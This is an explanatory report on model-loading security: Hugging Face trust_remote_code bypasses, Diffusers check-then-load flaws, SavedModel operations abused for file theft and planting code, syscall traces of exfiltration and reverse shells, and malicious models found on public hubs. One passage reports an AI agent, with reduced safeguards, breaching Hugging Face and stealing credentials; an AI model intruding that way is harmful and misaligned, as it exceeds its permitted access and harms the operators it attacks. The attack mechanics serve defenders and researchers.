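Some models need code that no library includes, such as a new way of representing the order of words. Their repositories on Hugging Face and similar sites therefore contain Python files as well as weights. Transformers, Hugging Face's main library for loading models, has a setting called `trust_remote_code` that controls whether these files run. When a program calls `from_pretrained` with the repository's name, the library downloads `config.json`, which describes the model. If the model needs the repository's own code, the library stops unless the setting is on. If it is on, the library imports the Python files, which run with all the permissions of the user's account.

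Siddiq and colleagues counted the repositories on five model-sharing sites that contain such code. They looked for a `custom_code` tag or for files whose names suggest custom code, such as those beginning with `modeling_`.

| Site | Share with custom code | Number with custom code | All repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch Hub | 100% | 26 | 26 |
| OpenMMLab | 100% | 16 | 16 |
| ModelScope | 4.6% | 3,193 | 68,736 |
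| OpenCSG | 3.2% | 6,165 | 192,556 |
| Hugging Face | 1.7% | 36,697 | 2,107,935 |

The total of about 46,000 includes repositories that matched only by file name, so some may load without running their own code. The team traced the 128,487 Python files and found that 67,009 could run during loading.

It then ran several code scanners over those files. Bandit, which looks for poor security practice in Python, flagged 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, but 78% of its findings there were `assert` statements, which are rarely dangerous. YARA, which searches for known malicious patterns, flagged 7%, mostly because files resembled a 3D graphics format. The study therefore shows how many people might run a stranger's code, but does not estimate how often that code is malicious.

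Siddiq and colleagues also read more than 600 online discussions of the setting and its PyTorch Hub equivalent. Some developers thought the setting only let the library read a model's description. Others confused it with choosing a fixed version of the repository.

### CVE-2026-4372: a setting that names code

Leaving `trust_remote_code` off should protect a user from code in the repository. Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* describes a Transformers flaw that let a single field in `config.json` bypass this protection.

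1. Transformers copied every field in `config.json` onto an object in memory, including fields meant only for the library's internal use.
2. One internal field selects the code for attention, the calculation by which a language model relates the words of its input to each other.
3. If the field's value looked like the name of a Hugging Face repository, Transformers treated it as a source of faster attention code for the GPU.
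4. An optional package called `kernels` downloaded that repository and imported it, which ran the attacker's code.

None of these steps checked `trust_remote_code`. The weights could be entirely harmless, and the model would work normally afterwards.

The sources disagree about who was exposed. OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* lists every version before 5.3.0, while Pluto Security lists only versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and only with `kernels` installed. The narrower range is more convincing because Pluto Security identified the release that introduced the vulnerable code. It counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions over roughly six months, a figure repeated in SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Hugging Face Transformers library allowed arbitrary code execution*, but only about 1.7 million downloads of `kernels` in the same period. The `kernels` count is the better guide to how many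 machines were at risk, though neither count measures this directly because downloads include automated and repeated installations.

### Checking one thing and loading another

Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, also has a `trust_remote_code` setting. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) reports ways to bypass it. Diffusers loaded a model in two stages. It first downloaded the repository and checked whether the model's description specified custom code. It then reread the description from disk, worked out which code to load and imported it. The second stage had no effective check of its own, so an attacker only had to make it load code that the first stage had missed.

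In CVE-2026-44827, when the user did not request custom code, the second stage inserted Python's empty value, `None`, into a file name and looked for `None.py`. The first stage did not look for that file, so a repository that contained one could run code without permission.

CVE-2026-45804 arose because Diffusers fetched the description with one request and the rest of the repository with another, and each request asked for the latest version. An attacker who changed the repository between the two requests could pass the check with a harmless description and then supply a malicious one. The gap was only about 0.3 seconds in the researchers' tests, but the owner of a popular repository could repeatedly make the change and quickly undo it, and would eventually catch some downloads.

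CVE-2026-44513 covers three further variants. In one, the user combined a model from one repository with code from another, and Diffusers looked for the code only in the first repository's file list. In the other two, the model was already on the user's disk, so Diffusers skipped the download stage and the check within it. Fluid Attacks' *Remote command execution In diffusers* attributes all three to the check being inside the download function instead of at the point where Diffusers loads code. Version 0.38.0 moved the check there, according to Mascellino's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (2026).

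Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. In the classic example, a program checks whether a user may read a file, then opens it by name, and someone replaces the file in between. Linux avoids the problem within a single `openat` call because the returned descriptor refers to the same file that the kernel checked. The nearest equivalent for a model repository is a commit hash, which identifies one version. A loader that looks up the hash once and uses it for every later request can't receive files from another version partway through.

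Zaban and Shani trace all the Diffusers flaws to this error, but only the 0.3-second attack depends on the files changing. In the `None.py` case, the files stay the same and two parts of the program apply different rules to them. A fixed commit hash would therefore stop the timing attack but not `None.py`, while a check at load time can stop both. Zaban and Shani also found a timing flaw in Transformers, where the code could change after a user had agreed to run it. The library printed a warning but still ran the new code.

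The consent check can also come too late. CERT/CC's security note *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (VU#456290, 2026) describes a fault in Transformers versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1. When a repository included custom code for generating text, Transformers downloaded the code and saved it in a local folder before asking the user for permission to run it. If the user refused, the code did not run, but it stayed on disk, and under some conditions a later load that the user did trust might run it. Even if the code never ran, the process had already made network and file-writing calls that the user had not agreed to. No patch was available when CERT/CC published the note on 1 September 2026.

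Zaban and Shani report that in July 2026, code hidden in a malicious dataset ran on one of Hugging Face's machines, and the intruder then stole credentials and reached several internal systems. OpenAI attributed the intrusion to its own models, whose safeguards it had reduced for an evaluation.

### Memory errors in parsers

A model file that neither contains nor names code can still let an attacker take over a process by exploiting a bug in the program that reads the file. Much of the software that parses model files is written in C or C++ for speed, and these languages don't automatically prevent a program from writing outside the memory set aside for its data. If a file gives a false size for a piece of data and the parser uses that size without checking it, the parser may overwrite neighbouring memory. If that memory holds the address of a function, the attacker may be able to replace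 the address and make the process run instructions of their choice. Those instructions can make any system call the process is allowed to make.

PyTorch's restricted mode was open to this kind of attack (CVE-2026-24747). According to GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026), the restricted unpickler allowed SETITEM, the instruction in line 8 of the example above, to act on objects that were not dictionaries, and did not check that the stated number of values matched the amount of data in the file. Either flaw could corrupt memory, and version 2.10.0 fixed both. An allowlist of functions can't prevent such an attack, because the file doesn't need to call a forbidden function.

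GGUF files have caused similar trouble in llama.cpp, a popular C++ program that uses them to run language models. A GGUF file includes the model's vocabulary, the pieces of text it can read and produce. CVE-2025-49847 was a flaw in how llama.cpp checked whether a piece would fit in the space available. The program converted the piece's length to a smaller integer type, so a huge length could become negative and pass the check. It then copied the data using the original length.

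Memory errors are harder to exploit than pickle. A malicious pickle only needs to contain the name of a function to call, and it works the same way on most machines. An attack on memory usually depends on the exact version of the program, and operating systems place code and data at unpredictable addresses to make such attacks fail. A failed attempt typically crashes the process.

### How the formats compare

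In this table, "by design" means that the format's normal features can run arbitrary code. "By defect" means that an attacker needs a bug in the loader.

| Format | By design? | By defect? | Through accompanying files? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle | Yes, with the ordinary unpickler | Yes, in restricted mode (CVE-2025-32434, CVE-2026-24747) | Yes, if the model's classes come as separate code |
| Keras (`.keras`) | Only with safe mode off | Yes (CVE-2025-1550 and later flaws) | Yes, if the model needs custom classes |
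| SavedModel (TensorFlow) | Yes, because it stores a program | Possible in the parser | Not usually needed |
| ONNX | No, because it allows only a limited set of operations | Possible in the parser | Yes, through added libraries of operations |
| GGUF | No | Yes (CVE-2025-49847) | Only if the user also runs code from the repository |
| safetensors | No | Possible, but less likely | Yes, through Python files or `config.json` (CVE-2026-4372) |

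The entries for pickle, Keras, SavedModel and ONNX draw mainly on Digregorio and colleagues. Unlike a pickle program, the program stored in a SavedModel consists of TensorFlow's own operations, and much of it runs when the model is used. Some of these operations can read and write files. A safetensors file contains a short JSON header and the raw numbers. The format's main parser is written in Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors.

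Choosing safetensors or GGUF over pickle removes the easiest attack. But users often load a whole repository, and its other files can also carry an attack. An attacker could still exploit CVE-2026-4372 through a repository with safetensors weights, because the attack was in `config.json`.

### Who is responsible for safe loading?

The developers of these libraries generally hold that users must decide whom to trust. The documentation for `torch.load` tells users to load only data they trust. Google's security team told Digregorio and colleagues that "models are code" and that a truly safe mode isn't possible in Python. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the maintainers of Diffusers advised people who couldn't update immediately to load only from trusted, audited sources.

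The Keras flaws lend some support to the claim that no setting can guarantee safety. Researchers got around the fix for CVE-2025-1550 by reusing Keras's own functions, and they found that safe mode did not cover `.h5` files. Few users can audit what they load. Someone reading the malicious `config.json` would have seen one extra field with a plausible name, and would have needed to know the library's internals to recognize the danger. A trusted source may not stay trustworthy either, because an attacker can take over its account.

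The names of settings also affect what users believe. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models. When shown Keras code, 44 were concerned that a model might run arbitrary code with safe mode off, but only 8 were concerned with it on. For PyTorch's `weights_only`, the number fell from 28 to 13. The sample was small and recruited partly through social media, but the word "safe" had a large effect. The researchers want developers to require users to turn on insecure older formats explicitly, and to show clear warnings.

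Better defaults help only users who install a version that includes them. Nearly three months after the fix for CVE-2026-4372, Pluto Security found that vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly Transformers downloads.

Siddiq and colleagues go further and propose that the sites run untrusted custom code in a sandbox by default. A sandbox limits what the code can reach once it runs, so users wouldn't have to judge a stranger's code and developers wouldn't have to close every gap in a loader. None of the five sites they studied provides a comprehensive sandbox for code that runs during loading.

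## Can a model do harm using only the framework's own operations?

A TensorFlow model can read its user's private files even if it contains no Python code and the software that loads it has no defect. TensorFlow's SavedModel format stores a model as a graph of operations, some of which are documented ways to read files, write files or contact other machines. An attacker can use these operations instead of Python code in the model's repository or a pickle file that names a dangerous function.

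### A model as a graph of operations

A SavedModel is a directory. Its main file, `saved_model.pb`, holds the computation graph, which specifies the operations to run and the data each one works on, according to JFrog's *TensorFlow SavedModel with malicious operators*. The trained weights are in separate files. TensorFlow's *Using the SavedModel format* calls a SavedModel a complete program, which runs without the code that built the model.

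Here is a simplified graph for a model that classifies photographs:

```
path    = Placeholder
bytes   = ReadFile(path)
pixels  = DecodeJpeg(bytes)
scores  = MatMul(pixels, weights)
```

`Placeholder` stands for a value that the caller supplies, here the location of a photograph. `ReadFile` fetches the file's contents, `DecodeJpeg` turns them into pixels, and `MatMul` multiplies the pixels by the weights. The model file contains only the names of these operations and the connections between them. The compiled C++ code that performs the operations and makes any system calls is already on the user's machine as part of TensorFlow.

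Graphs have good reasons to use the operating system. A language model may look up words in a vocabulary file, a training graph has to save checkpoints, and developers want to print or inspect values while a model runs. The table shows four operations and the main system calls each typically causes on Linux.

| Operation | Intended use | Main system calls |
|---|---|---|
| `ReadFile` | Load an image or other input | `newfstatat`, `openat`, `pread64`, `close` |
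| `MatchingFiles` | List the files in a dataset | `openat`, `getdents64` (lists a directory) |
| `PrintV2` | Print values for a developer | `write`, preceded by `openat` if the output goes to a file |
| `RpcCall` | Exchange data with another machine | `sendmsg`, `recvmsg`, after `socket` and `connect` |

Some of these abilities are easy to overlook. `PrintV2`, the operation behind the Python function `tf.print`, can print to a file as well as to the screen if the developer gives a file path as the destination, according to TensorFlow's documentation. The debugging operation `DebugIdentity` passes its input on unchanged and also sends a copy elsewhere. A newer version, documented in TensorFlow's *tf.raw_ops.DebugIdentityV2*, writes the copy out in the same way. Adding such an operation to a model doesn't change its predictions.

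### TensorAbuse

TensorFlow offers thousands of functions, but an attacker can use only those that end up in the saved model. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *My model is malware to you*, call these functions persistent. Matrix multiplication is persistent because TensorFlow records it as an operation and runs it wherever somebody uses the model. A function that draws a chart on the developer's screen runs once on that machine and leaves nothing in the file, so it is not persistent.

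The team developed one technique to find the persistent functions and another that used large language models to classify what each could do. In TensorFlow 2.15.0 they identified 1,083 persistent functions, with five main capabilities that include file access and network messaging. They used 20 of these functions to build attacks they named TensorAbuse. The 20 are a better measure of the danger than the full count, since a function can be persistent and do nothing but arithmetic. But 20 is a minimum, because the team needed only enough functions to make its attacks work.

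From the 20 functions they made five basic building blocks, and from those they made four complete attacks. Digregorio and colleagues, who later ran the example models, describe what each one does:

- The file leak reads a sensitive file, such as a private key, and sends it to the attacker's server.
- The address leak makes a request to the attacker's server, which reveals the victim's IP address.
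- The code-planting attack creates a Python file that Python will import in place of a widely used library.
- The login attack adds the attacker's public key to the list of keys that may log in to the victim's account, then sends the account's username to the attacker.

An attacker can learn from the leaked address that somebody is running the model, and roughly where. The login attack needs this address as well as the username, and the connection that delivers the username reveals both. The login still fails if the machine doesn't accept remote logins or a firewall blocks them, as would be usual for a laptop on a home network.

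Zhu and colleagues list arbitrary code execution among their results, and the code-planting attack achieves it after a delay. The model only writes a file. The attacker's code runs when the user next starts a Python program that imports the library, perhaps days later and in a process unrelated to the model. Someone investigating that process would find ordinary Python code with no obvious link to TensorFlow.

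### Four core functions

Nabeel and Starov (2025), in *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs*, searched a later version, TensorFlow 2.18.0, for operations that could serve as parts of malware. They named four "core functions":

- **File read** lets an attacker survey the machine and collect passwords, keys or private data.
- **File write** lets an attacker plant a program, change a startup script or damage data.
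- **Network send** carries stolen data to the attacker.
- **Network receive** brings in commands or further malware.

Nabeel and Starov, both at the security company Palo Alto Networks, hold that effective malware needs all four. That is too strict, since the address leak uses only network send, and stealing a file takes only a read and a send. The list is more useful for sorting operations and noticing dangerous combinations. It also has no entry for starting a program. The researchers had no operation that did so directly, so their second example attack fetched a script from a server, saved it, and arranged for the user's command-line startup file to run it later.

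To find candidates, they built a language-model agent that worked through TensorFlow's source code, choosing at each step among four tools. One tool picked out functions that TensorFlow saves with a model. Another judged whether a function could perform one of the four core functions despite having a different official purpose. A third looked up TensorFlow's documentation, and the fourth searched the web for discussions and bug reports that might mention undocumented behaviour.

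The agent found, for example, `FixedLengthRecordDatasetV2`, which builds a training dataset by cutting a file into records of equal length. If the records are one byte long, it can read any file. `InitializeTableFromTextFile` also reads files, to fill a look-up table, and `SaveSlices` writes them, to store arrays of numbers. Nabeel and Starov publish seven such examples, which they checked by hand, but don't say how many the agent found in total, so nobody can compare that number with the 20 functions that Zhu and colleagues used. They also recommend that a person check the agent's sample code, because the language model sometimes wrote code that didn't fully work.

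Both of their sample attacks use `tf.py_function`, which wraps ordinary Python so that a graph can call it. According to TensorFlow's documentation, the body of the wrapped function is not saved in the graph. A victim who downloaded either model as printed would therefore receive a reference to missing Python code, and the attack would probably fail. The list of operations still holds, because TensorFlow has other ways to take data out of a dataset or a network reply within the graph. But Digregorio and colleagues ran the TensorAbuse models and observed their harmful behaviour, which is stronger evidence that such attacks work.

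The same limitation explains why forbidding Python code doesn't help. Keras's safe mode and pickle scanners look for Python code or the names of Python functions, and a SavedModel made of ordinary operations contains neither. An attacker who can use those operations to read a key and send it away has little need for Python. Nabeel and Starov describe the format as inherently more secure than pickle because it doesn't execute arbitrary Python. This is true as a comparison with pickle, but it doesn't prevent such an attack.

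### Why the harm usually comes at inference

Loading a SavedModel rebuilds the graph in memory and restores the weights. The operations in the model's main function run only when somebody gives the model an input, so the four TensorAbuse attacks take place during inference. The code in a malicious pickle file, by contrast, runs while the framework is reading the file.

Security companies describe the timing inconsistently. JFrog's page lists loading as the trigger. Protect AI's *Understanding Model Threats* classes the problem as a runtime threat, meaning one that begins when the model is used, but later warns of code that runs on loading. Both can be right, because TensorFlow runs some parts of a graph during loading, for instance to fill look-up tables from vocabulary files. However, the published demonstrations all act at inference.

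Loading a suspicious model and seeing nothing odd therefore doesn't show that it is safe to run. Running it on a few inputs is a better test, but graphs can contain conditions, so a model could behave normally until it receives a particular input. An older version of TensorFlow's security policy warns that a graph's behaviour may change with the parameters it receives.

Digregorio and colleagues searched Hugging Face but left out SavedModel files and inference, so their results do not show how common these attacks are.

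### The same operation with a different path

Zhu and colleagues tested their attacks against the scanners of Hugging Face and TensorFlow Hub, a site for sharing TensorFlow models, and against ModelScan, a widely used open-source scanner. None of the three detected any of the attacks. The team reported the results to Google, Hugging Face and ModelScan.

Scanners look for some operations by name, but a longer list of forbidden operations would not reliably separate malicious models from legitimate ones. Protect AI flags SavedModels that contain an operation able to read arbitrary files, but calls it only "potentially suspicious". According to JFrog, a scanner can't conclude much more from the name alone because many legitimate machine learning libraries use `ReadFile` and `WriteFile`. The photograph classifier above would be a false alarm. If its `path` were a fixed value that named a private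 key, the model would be malicious, but its list of operations would be the same.

JFrog therefore recommends looking at the paths as well. This works well when the caller supplies the path or the graph spells it out, but less well when the graph computes the path as it runs. TensorFlow has operations that join strings, so a path need not appear in the file in one piece. Nabeel and Starov's second attack used `MatchingFiles` to find the user's home folder, so the full path did not exist until the model was on the victim's machine.

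Another problem with JFrog's published checking script is that it loads the suspect model before listing the operations. According to the same page, the attack happens when the model is loaded. A safer scanner would parse `saved_model.pb` as data, without loading the model in TensorFlow.

Nabeel and Starov propose giving the graph to a language model with instructions to act as a security analyst. The model would first look for operations that could perform a core function, then for suspicious sequences, such as listing a directory, reading a file and passing the contents to DebugIdentity. Looking at sequences makes sense because each step has innocent uses, but few classifiers need all three in a row. The researchers don't report how many malicious models this method catches or how many harmless ones it flags. An attacker also chooses the names of the graph's nodes, which the language model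 reads, and could use them to mislead it.

### TFSMLayer: a SavedModel inside a Keras model

Protect AI advises people to avoid SavedModel where possible and points out that Keras 3 recommends its own `.keras` format instead. But loading a `.keras` file could also load a SavedModel. Keras 3 has a layer called TFSMLayer, which lets a Keras model use an existing SavedModel as one of its parts. The `.keras` file stores only the path to the SavedModel, and Keras loaded whatever SavedModel it found there, even with safe mode on.

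Digregorio and colleagues came across this behaviour while tracing harmless models that used the layer, when their tool detected Keras reading files outside the model being loaded. They built versions of all four TensorAbuse attacks that worked through TFSMLayer and reported the problem privately to the Keras team. The team confirmed the problem and already knew about it.

The flaw became public in April 2026. GitLab's *CVE-2026-1462* (2026) gives three causes: Keras loaded external SavedModels unconditionally, stored paths that an attacker could control, and did not validate the layer's description when rebuilding it. The attacker's operations then ran at inference, with the victim's privileges. The attacker also has to put the SavedModel where the victim's process can read it, which is easy if it is in the same downloaded repository as the Keras model that refers to it.

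GitLab lists every version before 3.13.2 as affected, while OSV's *Safe Mode Bypass in keras-team/keras* (2026) lists only version 3.13.0. The wider range is more plausible because TFSMLayer existed long before 3.13.0. Anyone who relied on OSV's record might wrongly conclude that an older installation was safe.

A scanner that examined only the `.keras` file would have found a standard layer and a path. To determine whether the model was safe, it would have had to follow the path and analyse the second model's graph, which is difficult for the reasons described above.

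### If models are programs, is this a vulnerability?

TensorFlow's security policy describes models as programs that TensorFlow executes, and equates using an untrusted model with running untrusted code. Anyone who loads an untrusted graph should assume that the process "effectively executes arbitrary code". The policy tells users to run untrusted models in a sandbox, and makes whoever runs the service responsible for isolating one customer's models from another's.

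TensorFlow doesn't treat TensorAbuse as a vulnerability, because under its security policy a flaw counts as one only if it arises in a use the policy describes as safe, and running an untrusted model is not such a use. Even an operation that corrupts memory counts only if an attacker can exploit it through a benign, production-grade model. PyTorch likewise tells its users that models are programs, and doesn't consider the risks of running untrusted ones to be vulnerabilities.

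The policy is hard to fault as a statement about TensorFlow's code. `ReadFile` reads the file it is given, so there is no mistake to correct, and removing the operation would break legitimate models. The policy may slightly overstate the danger, since the published attacks had to plant files and wait for another program to run them. But it is a prudent assumption, because no one has shown that the remaining operations are harmless in combination.

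The TFSMLayer case shows that whether harmful behaviour is treated as a vulnerability depends heavily on what the developers have promised. It ran the same operations as TensorAbuse, and a stolen key would harm its owner equally in either case. But TFSMLayer led to a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, because Keras's safe mode was supposed to keep attacker-controlled code from running, whereas TensorFlow had offered no such protection.

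The policy is less realistic about what users can be expected to do. It asks them to decide whether a model is trustworthy and, if it isn't, to build a sandbox around it. But it also says "there are no good ways to detect malicious models", so users have little to go on except the model's origin. Meanwhile, TensorFlow's guide to SavedModel recommends the format for sharing because it doesn't need the original code. TensorFlow's Japanese edition of the guide adds a caution that models are code, but the loading function it teaches runs the model in the user's own process, with access to everything in the user's account.

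The sharing sites that Siddiq and colleagues studied don't provide the missing protection, and a clean scan of a TensorAbuse model may reassure people who would otherwise have been careful. Digregorio and colleagues, who studied unsafe loading, concluded that awareness of these risks remains limited among both model users and framework developers. Most model sharing therefore doesn't follow the policy, which would require a sandbox for every SavedModel from a stranger.

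Such a sandbox could be fairly simple for a model that only makes predictions. All four TensorAbuse attacks either connect to an outside machine or write a file outside the model's folder, and an image classifier doesn't need to do either.

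## What can hostile code do from inside a model process?

Hostile code in a model process has the permissions of the process's account, so what an attacker gains depends on what that account can access. Machines that run models often hold other people's models and data, credentials for model-sharing sites and cloud storage, and expensive processors that are idle for part of the day.

### File calls

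Hostile code can steal credentials from a researcher's home folder, which may contain private login keys, an access token saved by Hugging Face's client library, and keys for a cloud company's command-line tools. If the token permits uploads, the attacker can use it to publish a poisoned version of a model that people already trust. One of the malicious models that Ali and Case found read `/root/.bash_history`, which records the root user's typed commands, which sometimes include passwords.

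On a server, operators often supply secrets as environment variables instead. Hostile code can read another process's variables by opening `/proc/<number>/environ`, which the kernel normally allows if both processes run under the same account. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a campaign, discovered by JFrog, in which a fake Llama model read `/proc/1/environ`. That file holds the environment of the first process in a container, which may still include secrets that a start-up script removed before launching the model.

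The fake model also looked for a Kubernetes token. Kubernetes is software that runs containers across a cluster of machines, and by default it gives each container a file with a token for making requests to the cluster's control system. Some tokens permit almost nothing, while others let the holder read every secret in the cluster.

Operators often keep models on a shared volume, which is storage that many containers use at once, so that each container doesn't need its own copy. Hostile code in one container can then read the weights of every model on the volume. Code in a second model from the same campaign searched `/scratch/models` and Hugging Face's download cache, along with the settings for databases and a messaging system. Weights take longer to steal than keys because they are much larger. At one gigabit per second, a 65-gigabyte model takes about nine minutes to send, while a private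 key of a few kilobytes takes less than a second.

If the volume is writable, the attacker can replace another model's file with a malicious pickle. Its code runs in the next process that loads the file, perhaps in a container with better credentials, and the attacker needs no network connection between that process and the compromised one. Write access also lets an attacker alter training data or delete the checkpoints of a long training run.

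An attacker can also use file writes to keep access after the model process ends. Ali and Case list additions to the user's login keys, scheduled jobs and shell start-up files, as well as fake library files such as `torch.py`. TensorAbuse's code-planting attack uses the last method. These methods work well on a workstation. In a container, most of the changes disappear when the operator replaces it, but anything written to a shared volume remains.

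### Network calls

On a cloud machine, hostile code may be able to get credentials without opening a file. The large cloud companies provide a metadata service that programs on the machine can reach at 169.254.169.254. The service supplies temporary credentials for whatever role the operator has given the machine, which might allow it to read the storage where a company keeps its models. The request uses the same system calls as any other web request (`socket`, `connect`, `sendto` and `recvfrom`). A legitimate loader may make the same request before fetching weights from private storage.

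The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face began with a malicious dataset. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) describes two ways the intruder got in. Elastic, a security company, explains that both used the same loader, which ran in a Kubernetes container and followed a configuration supplied with the dataset. The intruder first exploited a feature of the HDF5 data format that lets a file refer to data in another file. This made the loader disclose local files, including secrets from the environment and the program's source code, before any hostile code had run. The intruder then ran code hidden in a template.

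From there, the intruder took control of the machine running the container and collected cloud and cluster credentials, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026). Elastic says the whole intrusion involved about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models.

An attacker who has collected secrets still has to get them out. In the JFrog campaign, hostile code in the models uploaded the secrets to a Hugging Face repository, using an access token stored in the code. Many model servers need to download models from Hugging Face, so a rule that allows connections only to that address would not have stopped the theft. The connection is encrypted, so the system calls don't show whether the process is downloading weights or uploading a password. ThreatRoundup recommends blocking uploads at a proxy,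 a server that relays web requests. The proxy would have to decrypt the requests to do this.

Hostile code can also send secrets out without calling `connect`. With UDP, a protocol for sending separate messages, it can create a socket and pass both the data and the destination to a single `sendto` call.

### Process calls

With `execve`, hostile code can run any program that the account may run. Operators sometimes strip containers of shells and download tools for this reason. That helps less on a machine learning host, where the runtime usually includes a Python interpreter that can do the same things. With `clone`, the attacker can start a separate process that continues after the model has loaded, so the user sees a working model and no error.

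Hostile code can also attack other processes that run under the same account. It can stop a monitoring program with `kill`, or use `ptrace`, a debugging call, to read and change another process's memory. The memory of another model server may hold users' prompts, access keys and weights that are encrypted on disk. Some Linux distributions, including Ubuntu, by default let a process use `ptrace` only on its own descendants. A container usually hides processes outside it, so the danger is greatest on a workstation or where several models share one container.

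An attacker may want to use idle processors to mine cryptocurrency. On an ordinary server, the attacker would have to install a mining program and gain access to a GPU. A model process may already have the GPU open, along with a framework that can run arithmetic on it. Hostile code could mine with that framework without calling `execve`. It would still need to exchange short messages with a mining pool, a service that divides the work among many machines, and this traffic can reveal the mining.

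### Memory calls

The call `memfd_create` creates a file that exists only in memory. Hostile code can write a program into it and start the program with `execve`, leaving nothing on the disk for a scanner to find. It can also use `mmap` and `mprotect` to run injected machine code without any file.

Hostile code can also interfere with requests inside the process's memory, without a system call. Python lets a running program replace its functions, so an attacker could replace the one that handles requests with a version that keeps a copy of every prompt. The server would behave normally until the code sent the copies out, and it might still seem normal then if the code sent them with ordinary replies.

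### How ordinary calls add up to theft

This simplified trace shows a process stealing a private key:

```
1  openat("/home/ana/.ssh/id_rsa", O_RDONLY) = 5
2  read(5, ..., 4096) = 2602
3  socket(AF_INET, SOCK_STREAM, 0) = 6
4  connect(6, <outside address>) = 0
5  sendto(6, ..., 3472) = 3472
```

Line 1 opens the key file and line 2 reads its 2,602 bytes. Lines 3 and 4 connect to another machine, and line 5 sends 3,472 bytes there. The kernel checks each call separately and allows all five. The same calls would be routine if the file held a model's vocabulary and the address belonged to her employer's logging service.

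The order of the calls isn't enough to identify theft either. Ali and Case give the example of a model that reads `/etc/hosts`, a list of network names and addresses, and then connects to a server to download weights. To distinguish this from theft, they check whether the calls share a file or a socket and whether the amounts of data match. In the trace above, 3,472 is about a third more than 2,602. Base64, a common way of writing binary data as text, increases the size of data by the same proportion. An attacker can weaken these links by compressing the key, waiting before sending it, or passing it to another process.

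The system calls can also vary. Ali and Case's trace of the TensorAbuse file leak shows `pread64` and `sendmsg` instead of `read` and `sendto`.

### How a remote shell works

A shell is a program that reads commands and runs them. In a reverse shell, the victim's machine makes the connection to the attacker, because firewalls commonly block incoming connections but allow outgoing ones. The usual steps are:

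1. `socket` and `connect` open a connection to the attacker's machine.
2. Three `dup2` calls make the process's standard streams, descriptors 0, 1 and 2, refer to that connection.
3. `execve` replaces the program with a shell, which inherits the descriptors.

The shell now reads its commands from the network and sends the results back. Servers also use `dup2` for harmless purposes, such as sending error messages to a log file.

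Ali and Case found a live example in March 2026. A Hugging Face repository supposedly held a Qwen2 language model, which would have needed about 300 megabytes of weights, but its weights file was only 10.2 kilobytes. Loading it started a chain of four processes, and the system calls didn't all come from one of them. The calls also didn't follow the usual order, because bash can open network connections itself and the shell was already running when the connection began. The repository had 108 downloads in the three days before Ali and Case reported it, and Hugging Face removed it within two days.

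### Eight classes of behaviour

Ali and Case describe 195 patterns of harmful behaviour, each an ordered sequence of actions, and sort them into eight classes.

| Behaviour class | Patterns | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive information theft | 83 | Reading keys, tokens or details of the machine and sending them out |
| System manipulation | 34 | Deleting logs, changing permissions or firewall rules |
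| Backdoor and persistence | 21 | Adding a login key, scheduled job or start-up script |
| Remote control | 16 | Opening a reverse shell, relaying traffic to other machines |
| Malicious code execution | 15 | Starting a shell, downloading and running a script |
| Privilege escalation | 11 | Becoming root, loading a kernel module, leaving a container |
| Ransomware | 8 | Encrypting files, leaving a ransom note |
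| Cryptojacking | 7 | Mining cryptocurrency on the victim's processors |

System manipulation is the broadest class. Much of it is meant to hide an attack or weaken the machine's defences, for instance by inserting false log entries or giving a process an innocent-looking name. But it also includes writing a script to a temporary folder, which is often just preparation for running it.

Hostile code can try to escalate its privileges in several ways. It can call `setuid(0)` to become root, but the kernel refuses unless the process already has the right to switch accounts. It can also call `setns`, which moves the process into another process's view of the machine and can let it escape a container. Exploiting defects in the GPU driver could also escalate its privileges.

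The number of patterns in a class doesn't show how common the behaviour is. Information theft has 83 patterns, largely because there are many kinds of secret to steal and more than one protocol for sending them. Ali and Case drew the patterns from reported malicious models and from documented attacks on computers in general. Of the 41 malicious models they found in their main scan, only one stole information. Thirty involved malicious code execution, 14 remote control, four system manipulation and one privilege escalation. Some models fell into more than one class. None involved ransomware, cryptojacking or persistence.

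The labels can also be misleading. One TensorAbuse model reveals the victim's IP address, but Ali and Case's tool labeled it as stealing hardware information because the process read `/proc/cpuinfo` before sending data out. TensorFlow also reads that file in harmless runs, so the model probably sent no hardware details.

### Malicious models found in public

For their main scan, Ali and Case ran 145,000 models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026. Of these, 105,000 came from Hugging Face, 30,000 from ModelScope and 10,000 from Kaggle. All 41 malicious models were on Hugging Face. Most looked like demonstrations by security researchers. The names of 33 contained "bypass", "poc" (proof of concept) or "rce" (remote code execution), and 35 had no recorded downloads.

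Ali and Case counted only two of the 41 as real-world malware. One was the fake Qwen2 model. The other was disguised as a small add-on for an existing model, and it collected details of the machine and its environment variables and sent them to outside servers. They reported both to Hugging Face, but according to their list, the second was still online in September 2026, as were 28 others of the 41.

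It is hard to tell a demonstration from an attack. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) reports on two PyTorch models that opened a reverse shell, using a method that depended on whether the victim's machine ran Windows, Linux or a system such as macOS. ReversingLabs, the security company that found them, thought they looked like a test of a new technique. JFrog's researchers pointed out that demonstrations usually avoid doing harm, whereas these models gave a stranger control of the machine. The models had apparently gone unnoticed for more than eight months.

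The Malspark project examined all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 and found five malicious ones. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that all five were in the GGUF format. Two had a Windows program attached after the weights, in a part of the file that model loaders never read, so loading the model didn't run the program. Instead, the attacker had altered the chat template, which formats a conversation for the model, so that every reply began with a command. A user who ran the command would unpack and start the program.

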